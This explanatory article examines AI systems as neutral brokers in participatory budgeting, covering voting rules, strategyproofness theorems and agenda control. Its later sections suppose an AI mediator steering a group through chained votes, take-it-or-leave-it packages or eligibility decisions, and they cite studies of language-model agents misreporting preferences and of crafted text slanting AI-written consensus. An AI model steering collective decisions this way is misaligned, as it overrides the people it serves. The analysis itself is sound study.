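# AI systems as neutral brokers in collective funding and allocation decisions

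## What it means to broker a shared budget, and what "neutral" could mean

Many groups hold money in common and have to agree on how to spend it. A city sets aside part of its budget for projects that residents propose, a foundation collects donations for free software, and a housing association keeps a repair fund. In each case a broker, which may be a person, an office or a computer program, decides which proposals may compete, collects people's wishes, combines them into a list of funded projects and releases the payments. Officials, committees and simple counting programs have traditionally done this work, but organisers now hand parts of it to AI systems. Most of these are language models, which are programs trained on text to write, summarise and answer questions. People want an AI system, like an official, to produce a result that reflects only the group's wishes. They usually call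 this "neutral", a word that has at least four meanings.

### Public goods and free riding

Shared budgets mostly pay for public goods such as parks, street lighting and free software, which benefit many people whether or not they paid. It is hard to keep anyone from using such a good, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists eight features that different definitions emphasise, seven of which refine those two ideas.

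The difficulty is getting people to pay. Suppose nine neighbours are considering lighting their street, and brightness is proportional to the money spent. Full lighting costs 90 and is worth 20 to each of them, or 180 in all, so as a group they should buy it. But a neighbour who contributes 10 buys one ninth of the light, worth about 2.2 to them, and ends up about 7.8 worse off. The other eight together gain nearly 18 without paying for it. Each neighbour therefore does best by paying nothing, whatever the others do, and if all nine reason this way, the street stays unlit.

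This is the free rider problem, and it gets worse as groups grow. David Hume observed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Shame and concern for reputation limit free riding in small groups, and experiments confirm that they have less effect in large ones.

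Large groups usually respond by having the state tax everyone or a sponsor put up the money, so that contributing is no longer left to each individual. Someone still has to decide what to buy. Prices are little help because nobody pays at the point of use, so somebody has to ask people what they want and turn their answers into a decision.

### The stages of a funding decision

Participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and decide how to spend part of a public budget, shows the steps most clearly. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) describes the usual sequence, in which residents make proposals, the organisers draw up a shortlist and establish what each project would cost, residents vote, and the municipality reports back on the work. The vote comes late in the process. In Consul Democracy's *Participatory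 budgeting 2026*, a demonstration of software for running these processes, six of the nine phases come before it: information, accepting projects, reviewing them, selecting them, valuating them, and publishing their prices.

Researchers have nevertheless concentrated on the vote. Rey and Maly knew of only one exception in computational social choice, the field that uses computer science to study collective decisions. That exception, *Shortlisting Rules and Incentives in an End-to-End Model for Participatory Budgeting* (2020), uses separate rules for the shortlist and the allocation.

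Grant programmes and donation schemes can also be divided into five stages. AI systems now have some role in each stage, though the size of that role varies greatly.

The broker first decides who may take part and which projects may compete. Democracy Technologies' *The basic AI functionalities* describes participation platforms that use AI to flag unsuitable submissions. On one of them, Your Priorities, the software blocks flagged images and videos immediately, and a human administrator later decides whether to restore them.

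The descriptions that voters will read come next. *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (Sousa, Machado and Vaz, 2025) studies the use of generative AI to help residents formulate their proposals. AI can also help readers. *How AI helps residents make sense of public participation* (Martín, 2026), written on behalf of Go Vocal, a company that sells participation software, describes the company's tool for grouping residents' contributions and highlighting the main themes for other residents.

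The broker then collects preferences as ballots, donations or written comments. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), governments already use AI to analyse large volumes of citizen input. An AI system that votes on a person's behalf would go much further. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a forum post by critics of the idea, reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed such agents in February 2026. They would learn from a user's past actions and vote in online organisations that govern themselves through a blockchain.

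An aggregation rule is the formula that turns ballots or donations into funded projects or shares of money. Most such rules are plain arithmetic and need no AI. But in Deep Funding, a scheme for paying the developers of open-source software, AI models propose how to divide the money among projects, and a human jury checks them.

Last, someone makes the award and pays out the money. Albania's government went furthest in delegating this step to AI in 2025, when it named a system called Diella minister for public procurement.

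Human review at the end of this sequence offers less protection than it seems to, because the vote count will look normal even if a filter wrongly blocks a project or a summary leaves out its main attraction.

### Nine residents and a budget of 90

Nine residents share a budget of 90. Five live in the North and approve two projects there, N1 and N2, which cost 45 each. Four live in the South and approve one project, S1, which costs 40. Each project is funded in full or not at all.

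The broker applies the greedy rule, which Rey and Maly identify as the most widely used in practice. It ranks projects by votes and goes down the list, funding every project that fits into the remaining money and skipping any that does not. *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (2026) specifies that an order fixed in advance settles ties.

| Project | Votes | Cost | Money left when its turn comes | Result |
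|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 5 | 45 | 90 | funded |
| N2 | 5 | 45 | 45 | funded |
| S1 | 4 | 40 | 0 | not funded |

The South, with four ninths of the residents, gets nothing. The tie between N1 and N2 makes no difference, since both fit within the budget. Ranking projects by votes per unit of cost, a common variant, does not help the South either, because the northern projects score 0.111 and S1 scores 0.100.

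The problem persists with larger numbers. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) describes a hypothetical city of four districts with $400,000 to spend, where everyone votes for the projects of their own district. The most populous district takes the whole sum, and the 280,000 people in the other three get nothing. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) gives a similar hypothetical example with districts of 10,000, 9,900, 9,800 and 9,700 people, where roughly a quarter of the voters decide everything. Real residents do not vote so strictly by district, but Amsterdam did use a version of the greedy rule in its neighbourhood votes.

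The greedy result can be defended if each resident benefits in proportion to the money spent on projects they approve. Funding N1 and N2 then yields a total benefit of 5 × 90 = 450, while funding one northern project and S1 yields 5 × 45 + 4 × 40 = 385. The greedy rule has therefore found the highest available total. Southern residents can reply that four ninths of the budget is 40, exactly the price of S1, and that the total doesn't show who receives the benefit. Nelissen also calls the assumption behind such totals debatable, since an expensive project need not please its supporters more than a cheap one.

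### Four meanings of "neutral"

*Voting Methods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out two precise conditions from voting theory. One of them, anonymity, requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. The greedy rule meets this condition because the count is still five, five and four if a southerner and a northerner swap ballots.

Neutrality, in the formal sense, applies the same requirement to the options. If two options trade places on every ballot, they must trade places in the result. In budgeting, their prices must be swapped too. If S1 were the project with five votes and a price of 45, and N1 the one with four votes and a price of 40, the greedy rule would fund S1 and N2, so it passes this test as well. *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) proves that several other budgeting rules meet both conditions, and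 the same reasoning applies to the greedy rule. Reordering the voters doesn't change a sum, and a rule that depends only on costs and preferences doesn't use the projects' names.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with only two options, majority rule is the only method that satisfies both of these conditions and two modest additional ones: an option that everyone prefers must win, and an option that is winning or tied must become the sole winner if it gains support. With more options and a budget, many rules are both anonymous and neutral. The method of equal shares meets both conditions, as the greedy rule does. It gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend, and on the same nine ballots it would fund S1 and one northern project. Formal neutrality therefore doesn't determine which result is fair. Someone has to choose between the rules on other grounds, and that choice decides whether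 the South gets anything.

Ties can make even formal neutrality impossible. N1 and N2 have the same price and the same supporters, so swapping them changes no ballot. A rule that treats them alike must fund both or neither. If there is money for only one, the broker needs a fixed order or a lottery, and whoever sets the order favours one project over an identical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a more general result for elections with three or more candidates. If the number of voters is divisible by three, no method can always name a single winner, satisfy anonymity and neutrality, and reject any candidate whom all voters rank below the same rival.

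In everyday speech, a neutral person is one with no stake in the result. This kind of neutrality belongs to the broker rather than the formula, and neither kind guarantees the other. A clerk who lives in the North and applies the greedy rule to public ballots will get the same list as anyone else. A clerk from another city with nothing to gain can still favour the North by writing fuller descriptions of the kinds of project they know. An AI system owns no property in either district, but its developer or the office that commissions it may have interests, and patterns learned from training text can bias its descriptions without anyone intending it.

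Credible neutrality addresses the problem that participants usually cannot see a broker's motives. The term comes from Buterin's (2020) essay *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*. The essay defines a mechanism as an algorithm plus incentives. It takes in information from many people and produces a decision they care about. A mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone can easily see from its design that it does not favour or disfavour specific people. Participants must also be able to see that everyone else can see this, since each of them worries that the others will walk away. Buterin gives four rules for building such a mechanism.

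The designer of a neutral mechanism should not write specific people or outcomes into its rules. "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" (Ethereum's currency) meets this standard, but a rule that awards Bob 1,000 coins for his good work does not, even if Bob deserves them. The result should depend mostly on information from the participants.

The rules should be public, and outsiders should be able to verify that the broker followed them. Votes can stay secret, because cryptography can prove that a count is correct without revealing them.

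The mechanism should be simple, because a designer who can adjust fifty interacting parameters can probably find settings that produce any result they want. This is far harder with only one or two. A language model has billions of parameters, so the simplicity requirement is highly relevant to any plan to let one allocate money directly.

The mechanism should rarely change, because a designer who sets the rules early does not know who will later benefit from them. At each revision, the designer knows more about where friends stand and could change the rules to help them.

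The greedy rule does well on all four criteria. It names no one, anyone with the ballots and prices can repeat the count, it can be stated in one sentence, and a city can leave it unchanged for decades. But the South still gets nothing. Buterin concedes that neutrality is never total, that a credibly neutral mechanism can be terrible, and that an imperfectly neutral one may be the better choice until something better exists. Credible neutrality gives people a reason to trust that nobody rigged the rule against them in particular, but it doesn't make the rule good, and the South would be right to question whether it is.

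### Steering and misreporting

Either the broker or the participants can distort the result of a sound rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes manipulation by whoever sets the agenda or picks the voting method from manipulation by voters. Steering is a change in the result caused by the broker's own choices or biases, and strategic misreporting is when a participant states false preferences to get a better result.

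A broker can steer the outcome with a very small change. Suppose it estimates the cost of N2 at 46 instead of 45. The greedy rule funds N1, skips N2 because it no longer fits into the remaining 45, and funds S1. Raising the estimate by one unit has moved 40 to the South, though every ballot is unchanged and the count is correct. Many people would prefer this result, but the broker is still steering if it chose the figure to get it.

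A resident can gain by misreporting. Suppose that, at the original prices, one northerner also likes S1, though less than N2. An honest ballot would bring all three projects to five votes. If the tie-breaking order puts S1 first and N1 second, the rule funds those two but not N2. If the resident leaves S1 off the ballot, the rule funds N1 and N2 instead.

The two problems need different remedies, and a recount of the ballots would detect neither. A better aggregation rule may reduce the reward for a false ballot, but it does nothing about a broker who controls the cost estimates. An audit of those estimates may catch the broker, but it won't reveal what the northerner really wanted.

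## How participants can gain by misreporting what they want

Under the greedy rule, a northerner could get a better result by leaving S1 off their ballot. A strategyproof rule, under which nobody can ever gain by lying, would prevent this. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that almost no such rules exist for ordinary voting. Later work found some ways around their theorem, though each has a drawback.

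### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose the nine residents can afford only one of their three projects, and each votes for one. Four southerners vote for S1 and four northerners vote for N1. The last northerner prefers N2 to N1 and N1 to S1. Ties go to S1. If this resident votes honestly for N2, S1 and N1 tie with four votes each and S1 wins. If the resident votes for N1 instead, N1 wins, which the resident prefers to S1.

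A different rule would close this opening but create another. The theorem applies to rules that take a ranking of the options, without ties, from each voter and always name one winner. Voters may hold any ranking. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) states that with at least three options, every rule that is deterministic, onto and non-dictatorial is manipulable at some profile. A deterministic rule uses no lottery, an onto rule lets every option win for some set of ballots, and a dictatorial rule always picks the favourite of one particular voter. "Manipulable at some profile" means that for at least one combination of voters' rankings, a single voter does better by submitting a false one.

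To see why, suppose a rule is strategyproof and option x wins. If one voter then changes their ranking without moving anything from below x to above it, x must still win. Suppose y won instead. The voter must have ranked x above y originally, or they would have gained by submitting the new ranking. Since nothing moved from below x to above it, x is also above y in the new ranking. A voter who sincerely held the new ranking would therefore gain by submitting the old one, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof.

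It follows that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. If every ballot has a at the top and b at the bottom, a wins. If we then raise b to the top of one ballot after another, b wins by the end, so at some point one voter's change switched the winner from a to b. The rest of the proof moves a third option around the ballots to show that this voter's favourite wins whatever the others submit, which makes the rule a dictatorship. That last step is impossible with only two options, and majority voting is then strategyproof.

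The theorem also doesn't apply to a lottery. If the broker draws one ballot at random and funds the project ranked first on it, nobody gains by lying and every voter has the same chance of deciding the outcome, but a project with a single supporter may receive the whole budget. Switching from rankings to scores or donations doesn't remove the problem. Gibbard proved more generally that in any deterministic procedure with more than two possible outcomes and no dictator, some people's best move will depend on what others do.

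### Charging people for changing the result

Votes also carry little information about how much people care. UC Santa Barbara's *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* describe the Clarke tax, or pivotal mechanism, in which residents state a value in money and the government picks the outcome with the highest total of reported values. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays what the change costs everyone else, and the other residents pay nothing.

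Suppose a project costs 75, which Ines, Jonas and Karim would split equally.

| Resident | Value of project | Net value after paying 25 | Total net value for the other two | Decision without this resident | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50 | +25 | −10 | reject | 10 |
| Jonas | 30 | +5 | +10 | build | 0 |
| Karim | 10 | −15 | +30 | build | 0 |

The net values add up to +15, so the project goes ahead. Only Ines is pivotal, and she pays 10 on top of her share.

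Each participant does best by reporting honestly because the tax depends only on what the others report. The project is worth 25 to Ines, and she can have it for an extra 10. Any report above 10 gets her the same deal, while a report below 10 saves her the tax but loses her the project, leaving her 15 worse off. Jonas already gets what he wants without paying tax. Karim could stop the project by claiming a loss of more than 30, but he would then pay 30 to avoid a loss of 15. Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Clarke Tax* gives a similar example, in which a student who would lose 100 on a shared television claims a loss of 300, stops the purchase and owes a tax of 250.

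The 10 that Ines pays has to leave the group, so the three neighbours lose 10 of the 15 that the project was worth to them. If Jonas and Karim each received half of her payment, Karim could gain by claiming a loss of 20 instead of 15. The project would still go ahead, but Ines's tax would rise to 15 and Karim would collect 7.50 instead of 5.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that no better-designed tax can always avoid this kind of loss. According to lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, if each person might place any possible set of values on the options, no rule can be strategyproof, always choose the option with the highest total value, and have a balanced budget, meaning payments that sum to zero. The Clarke tax gives up the balanced budget, while an ordinary vote keeps it but may pick an option worth less in total.

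Payments can balance if the group includes someone whose preferences everybody knows, because that person can receive the taxes without affecting their size. A broker with no stake in the project seems suitable, but keeping the taxes gives it a reason to put divisive projects on the agenda, because it earns money only when somebody is pivotal.

The tax also fails against two people who cooperate. Suppose Ines and Jonas both overstate by 100, reporting +125 and +105. Without Ines the total is +90, and without Jonas it is +110. Neither is pivotal any longer, so nobody pays a tax. This project was worth funding anyway, but the same trick works for projects that aren't. If Karim stood to lose 100, honest reports would add up to −70 and stop the project. With the two overstatements they add up to +130, and the total stays positive if either Ines or Jonas is removed. The project goes ahead untaxed,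 and Karim loses 100 while Ines and Jonas together gain 30. Strategyproofness protects a group only from people who lie independently, and one person with two accounts could do what Ines and Jonas did.

### Proportional rules reward hidden approvals

In most participatory budgeting votes, residents approve projects and pay no tax. If all projects cost the same and voters want as many of their approved projects as possible, ranking projects by votes is strategyproof, meaning no voter can gain by misreporting, because dropping an approval can only hurt a project the voter wants. The northerner who hid S1 got two approved projects either way, and gained only because they liked N2 more. However, ranking by votes also gives the South nothing.

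Proportional rules protect groups like the South, but they give voters a reason to hide approvals. Proportional approval voting, for example, gives a set of projects 1 point for the first project in it that a voter approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. It adds up the points from all voters and picks the set with the highest total. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, considers five voters choosing three projects. Three approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. The set a, b and c wins with 8.5 points, against 8.17 for a, b and d. If one of the two who want d approves only d, then a, b and d wins by 7.33 to 7. That voter now gets three projects they want instead of two, because the other voters' ballots were enough to select a and b.

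Peters proves that no proportional rule can avoid this problem entirely, even under very weak definitions of "proportional" and "strategyproof". Let k be the number of projects to fund. The proportionality condition applies only when any two ballots are either identical or have no projects in common. It requires funding a project if at least 1/k of the voters approve that project and no other. The strategyproofness condition requires only that voters cannot, by leaving approved projects off their ballots, gain another project they approve while keeping all the approved projects they would have had anyway. A third condition forbids funding a project that nobody approves when at least k projects have some approval. No rule satisfies all three when k is at least 3, more than k projects compete, and the number of voters is a multiple of k.

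Peters found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, and then reduced it to steps a person can follow. Suppose there is money for three projects, and Ines approves a and b, Jonas approves c, and Karim approves d. Jonas and Karim are each a third of the voters, so c and d must win. Suppose the last place goes to a. If Jonas now approves a as well as c, the rule must still fund a, c and d, because otherwise he could hide a to get that result back. Ines gets only a from this. If she then approves only b, the rule must fund b, c and d, because funding both a and b would reward her for hiding a. More steps like these show that when Ines approves a and b, Jonas approves c, and Karim approves a and d, the rule must fund a, b and c. But Karim can then hide a, which restores the original ballots and gets him both a and d.

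The condition on the number of voters matters for small groups, since the solver found rules that work for some other sizes, but it matters little for a city. A stricter standard of proportionality protects any group of more than 1/(k + 1) of the voters who all approve only the same single project, whatever the other ballots are. Under that standard, the impossibility holds for every electorate of at least k² people, which is 100 voters for ten projects. Allowing different prices does not remove the problem, because projects of equal price are a special case of budgeting. Voters can also gain by hiding approvals under the method of equal shares.

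### Questions that people can safely answer honestly

These theorems all assume that people may have almost any preferences. On some questions, preferences are limited enough that a rule can leave no one able to gain by misreporting. Suppose a city is dividing money between parks and streets, and each resident has an ideal share for parks and likes a result less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Ines wants 20% for parks, Jonas 40% and Karim 60%. If the city uses the mean, parks get 40%, but Karim can raise that to 53% by asking for 100%. The median is also 40%, but Karim can't raise it, because any request above 40% leaves it unchanged and a lower one can only move it further from his ideal.

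A plain median still favours majorities. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, point out that if 100 voters want everything spent on one purpose and 99 want everything spent on another, the larger group's purpose gets the whole budget. They build on a remedy by Hervé Moulin, which adds fixed artificial ballots, called phantoms, before taking the median. With two purposes and n voters, n + 1 phantoms spaced evenly from 0 to 100% make the result proportional as well as strategyproof.

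This method works well for the nine residents if their budget of 90 can be split freely between North and South. Five want everything for the North and four want nothing for it. The ten phantoms are at 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1. The median of all nineteen figures is 5/9, so the North gets 50 and the South gets 40, in proportion to their populations. No resident could get a better result by exaggerating.

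With three or more purposes, separate medians usually don't add up to the budget. Freeman and colleagues therefore start all the phantom votes at zero and raise them until the medians do add up. They prove that nobody gains by lying under any rule of this type, as long as each voter's dissatisfaction is the sum of the gaps between the ideal and actual share for each purpose. One version is proportional, but it sometimes picks a division that could be changed to help some voters without hurting anyone. The only version that never does this favours majorities. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), de Berg, Freeman and colleagues found strategyproof rules outside this family, but proved that the same limits on fairness apply to all continuous rules that are strategyproof, anonymous and neutral.

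These results are most useful for dividing money among departments. They don't apply to N1, which must get its full cost of 45 or nothing, or to a resident who thinks a half-funded clinic is worthless.

The way votes are counted can also undo the protection against misreporting. Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards past work on public goods, used variants of median voting in two of its funding rounds. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, show that voters can manipulate such a rule if it ignores votes of zero. Suppose five voters give a project 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, for a median of 30. If two opponents give it nothing, the median stays at 30, but if they each give it a tiny amount, the median falls to 20.

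### Would an AI that knows people well escape the theorems?

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines digital representatives that learn a person's wishes through long use and negotiate with millions of others, first over matters such as traffic and building, and perhaps eventually over national public goods. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make a good economic argument for part of this. They argue that AI agents make it easier to find out what people want and so make more kinds of market workable. A resident who would never fill in a ballot on two hundred projects might let software do it, but the answers may still be dishonest.

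Under the revelation principle, if a procedure gives each person a best way to behave, given what they want and whatever others do, then a strategyproof rule that asks people directly what they want can achieve the same result. A broker can ask each person what they want and then carry out their best behaviour in the original procedure for them. Nobody has a reason to lie, since the broker already does what is best for each person. So where the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out a direct rule, it also rules out every such procedure based on interviews, browsing records or years of conversation.

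If an AI system infers ballots from residents' messages, the northerner who wants N2 can stop praising S1 to keep it off their ballot. If the system instead tries to get them the best result, they can be completely frank with it, and it will make the false report for them by leaving S1 off.

People seem to behave this way when they know that software is learning from them. In a lab experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that participants changed their behaviour depending on what they were told about a recommendation algorithm and whether they expected personal recommendations from it. Those participants stood to gain only better recommendations, and people would presumably have more reason to behave this way for a share of public money.

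Training an AI system on a group's feedback raises the same difficulty. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study systems that learn a group's preferences from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs. They show that one strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody. They also use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k people, any strategyproof method delivers in the worst case at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or a tenth for a group of ten. Their own method, which takes a median of what it learns from each person, is approximately strategyproof, but only with sufficiently varied data and further assumptions about the available choices.

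Free text gives participants more ways to manipulate an outcome than a ballot does. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that people can slant a consensus statement written by a language model by putting specially crafted text in their opinions, although a combination of defences substantially reduced the problem. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, looks at paid advisers whose reports a language model reads and later grades. An adviser's report should affect the grade only through its influence on the decision. If a consultant recommends a bridge and the model later grades that advice partly by rereading the consultant's report, the consultant has a reason to write whatever will raise the grade. Della Penna proves that this direct influence on the grade reduces the reward for honesty by at most 2Lε, where ε measures how far the report can shift the grade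 and L measures how strongly payment depends on the grade. With L at 100 and ε at 0.05, the reward for honesty must exceed 10 plus whatever the adviser stands to gain from the decision itself to guarantee an incentive to report honestly.

AI can help if it can check what people tell it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a revelation principle for settings in which verification rules out some false reports. When people have fewer possible lies, a rule has fewer conditions to satisfy, so it can achieve more outcomes. An AI system might confirm that someone lives in the South or takes the bus every day, but it's much harder to verify how much they would enjoy a park that doesn't exist yet. Old records are some help because people created them before knowing they would affect a budget, but that advantage fades once people know the next round will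 use new records. If a system could read preferences that people had no way to disguise, the theorems about misreporting would no longer apply, and residents would depend entirely on the system's accuracy and on whoever controlled it.

Krier expects some gaming and proposes rules to discourage it. Homeowners facing a developer would each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these figures into one offer with a common price. Krier argues that overstating this figure only risks losing the deal, which is right if the price doesn't depend on the person's own figure. But suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, all must agree, and the highest figure sets the price. If the developer is willing to pay 50 each, the owner who would accept 30 gains by asking for 45. Krier also suggests charging people who habitually name extreme prices, which would make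 large exaggerations expensive but wouldn't make honest reporting the best choice in every case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that bargaining failures of this kind come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI won't necessarily remove them.

### Is manipulation too hard or too rare to matter?

The theorems prove that opportunities to manipulate exist, not that they are common or that anyone will notice them. In a vote with 50,000 participants, one ballot rarely changes the outcome. To gain by misreporting, a voter also has to know roughly how others will vote. In the single-winner example, supporting N1 paid off only because S1 and N1 were tied.

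Some voting rules are hard to exploit even with a computer. Mathematicians, starting with Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, have shown that finding a useful false ballot can require an enormous search under certain rules, including a version of the single transferable vote. These results concern the worst case, though, and typical cases may be easy. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues summarise an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods with limited information. The Borda count, which gives points for each position in a ranking, was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, while instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, was comparatively difficult.

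It is hard to say how often real voters misreport, because a ballot doesn't reveal what the voter truly wanted, and researchers need a separate measure of preferences to compare it with. Many residents may also care about more than their own street. *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* (Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, 2025) shows that voting can produce better results if people give weight to others' interests, but it assumes this public spirit and does not measure it. Even a public-spirited voter could cast a false ballot to help a neighbour.

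The difficulty of manipulation will probably become less reassuring as people delegate their votes to AI. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models in procedures like those that assign pupils to schools. The models mostly reported truthfully under two strategyproof rules. Under rules that were not strategyproof, some of them misreported and got better matches, though under one complicated rule their false reports often left them worse off.

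In a small vote, a participant can work out which ballot benefits them most without a language model. Ten projects allow only 1,024 possible approval ballots, and a simple program can try them all if it is given everyone else's votes. Participants usually don't have those votes, so a broker can make manipulation much harder by keeping ballots and running totals hidden until voting closes, though the broker itself may still be able to see them.

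## How whoever runs the process can change the result

A broker who can see everyone's ballots has an advantage no voter has. The theorems about misreporting assume that the broker follows the rules. Other researchers assume that the broker pursues its own aims, and have found that it often has far more influence than any voter.

### Choosing the order of the votes

Suppose Ines, Jonas and Karim live on different streets and share a budget of 90. Each cares only about the money spent on their own street. The current plan gives each street 30. The broker puts one alternative at a time to a majority vote against the current plan, and the winner becomes the current plan for the next vote.

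| Vote | Current plan (Ines, Jonas, Karim) | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30, 30 | 0, 45, 45 | Jonas, Karim |
| 2 | 0, 45, 45 | 1, 0, 89 | Ines, Karim |
| 3 | 1, 0, 89 | 2, 1, 0 | Ines, Jonas |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 30, 30, 30 | all three |

The majority's preferences run in a circle, so the result depends on when the broker stops. A broker who wants to help Karim can stop after the second vote. If the broker stops after the third, 87 is left unspent and all three are worse off than at the start, although a majority approved every step.

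McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that such circles are normal when options differ in more than one dimension, as they do here because spending on each street can vary separately. A chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, even to one that everybody likes less than an available alternative. The theorem's only assumptions about preferences are that a small change in the plan makes only a small difference to how much someone likes it, and that no two people have matching preferences over any range of options. The exception is when there is an option that no majority would abandon. With one dimension and single-peaked preferences, the median of people's favorite options is such an option, but with several dimensions one exists only if people's wishes happen to balance around a point.

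To use this power, the broker has to know what people want and be free to hold as many votes as it needs. People must also vote for whichever option they prefer at each step without thinking ahead. Jonas, for example, would have been wise to turn down the 45 in the first vote. But foresight doesn't necessarily protect a group. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models voters who look ahead and an agenda setter who cannot commit to later proposals. The setter still gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently. This holds for any initial plan, under a condition that problems of dividing money satisfy.

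In practice, a broker will probably find it easier to lead a group towards the middle than towards an extreme. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller show that majority voting strongly favours outcomes near the centre of voters' wishes, and they expect plausible agendas to end there. Another response to agenda control is to vote on one dimension of the decision at a time, which Kenneth Shepsle examined in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979).

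Most participatory budgets put all the projects to a single vote, so McKelvey's theorem applies more directly to committees. It would also apply to an AI mediator that keeps revising a spending plan and asks the group each time whether the new draft is better than the last. The mediator could win a majority for every revision and still lead the group to a plan that few of them wanted.

### Choosing what happens after a "no"

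A broker can also gain a great deal from a single vote if people dislike the alternative enough. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level set by law. The model assumes that the official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what voters want, and that everyone votes.

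Suppose the median voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending by the same amount. If a "no" vote leaves spending at 60, this voter will prefer any amount between 60 and 140, so the official can win approval for nearly 140. If a "no" vote leaves spending at 20, the limit rises to nearly 180. For any fall-back below 100, the limit is 200 minus the fall-back. If all voters' preferences have this symmetrical shape, everyone who wants more than the median voter will also vote yes, and the proposal will pass. If the fall-back is 100 or more, no increase can win.

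The official's power comes from being the only one who can make proposals. If rivals could make them too, they would propose less than 140, and competition would push spending towards 100, whatever the fall-back was.

Making an official seek approval for every penny sets the fall-back at zero, which lets the official ask for the most, even though the rule looks like strict control. Romer and Rosenthal warn that zero-base budgeting, in which programmes must justify their whole budget afresh, could raise spending on essential services. They also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, although the old bridge's condition should not affect the new one's size. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters in their example approve a sum that they all think is too high.

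School budgets in Oregon provided a test of the model. Districts needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit, which depended on a tax base from 1916 that grew by 6% a year. Current officials couldn't change that base, and in many districts it was zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept spending at no less than the previous year's level if voters rejected a budget. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low fall-back. This is good evidence for the model because the reform changed the fall-back itself.

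The power to propose is more useful in some places than in others. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied votes in 544 New York school districts in 1975–76. Proposals in large districts were more like those of officials trying to maximise their budgets, while proposals in small districts were closer to what the median voter wanted. A defeat may also lead to another vote. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) models the Oregon system, which allowed a limited number of further votes. In *The Setter Model* (1990), Rosenthal acknowledges that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

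An AI system that assembles a package of projects for a yes-or-no vote would be in the superintendent's position. The same reasoning applies wherever its preferences differ from the voters', even if it doesn't want a bigger budget. A superintendent has to guess how large a budget voters will approve and will probably leave a margin for error. A system that had discussed the budget with every resident could make a much closer estimate and propose a package that voters find barely better than the fall-back.

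### Choosing what is on the ballot

Election control is changing the list of candidates or voters to get a particular result. Researchers have studied it formally since a 1992 paper by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. Control is constructive if the aim is to make an option win and destructive if the aim is to make it lose.

In the example of the nine residents, one eligibility decision can change which projects are funded. The budget is 90, N1 and N2 cost 45 each, and S1 costs 40. Suppose the broker strikes N2 from the list, perhaps because it doubts that the city owns the land. The greedy rule then funds N1 and uses the remaining 45 to fund S1. The South gets its project, and a recount would find nothing wrong. The broker has done its job if the city really doesn't own the land, but it has steered the result if it raised the question only about N2 because it wanted S1 to win.

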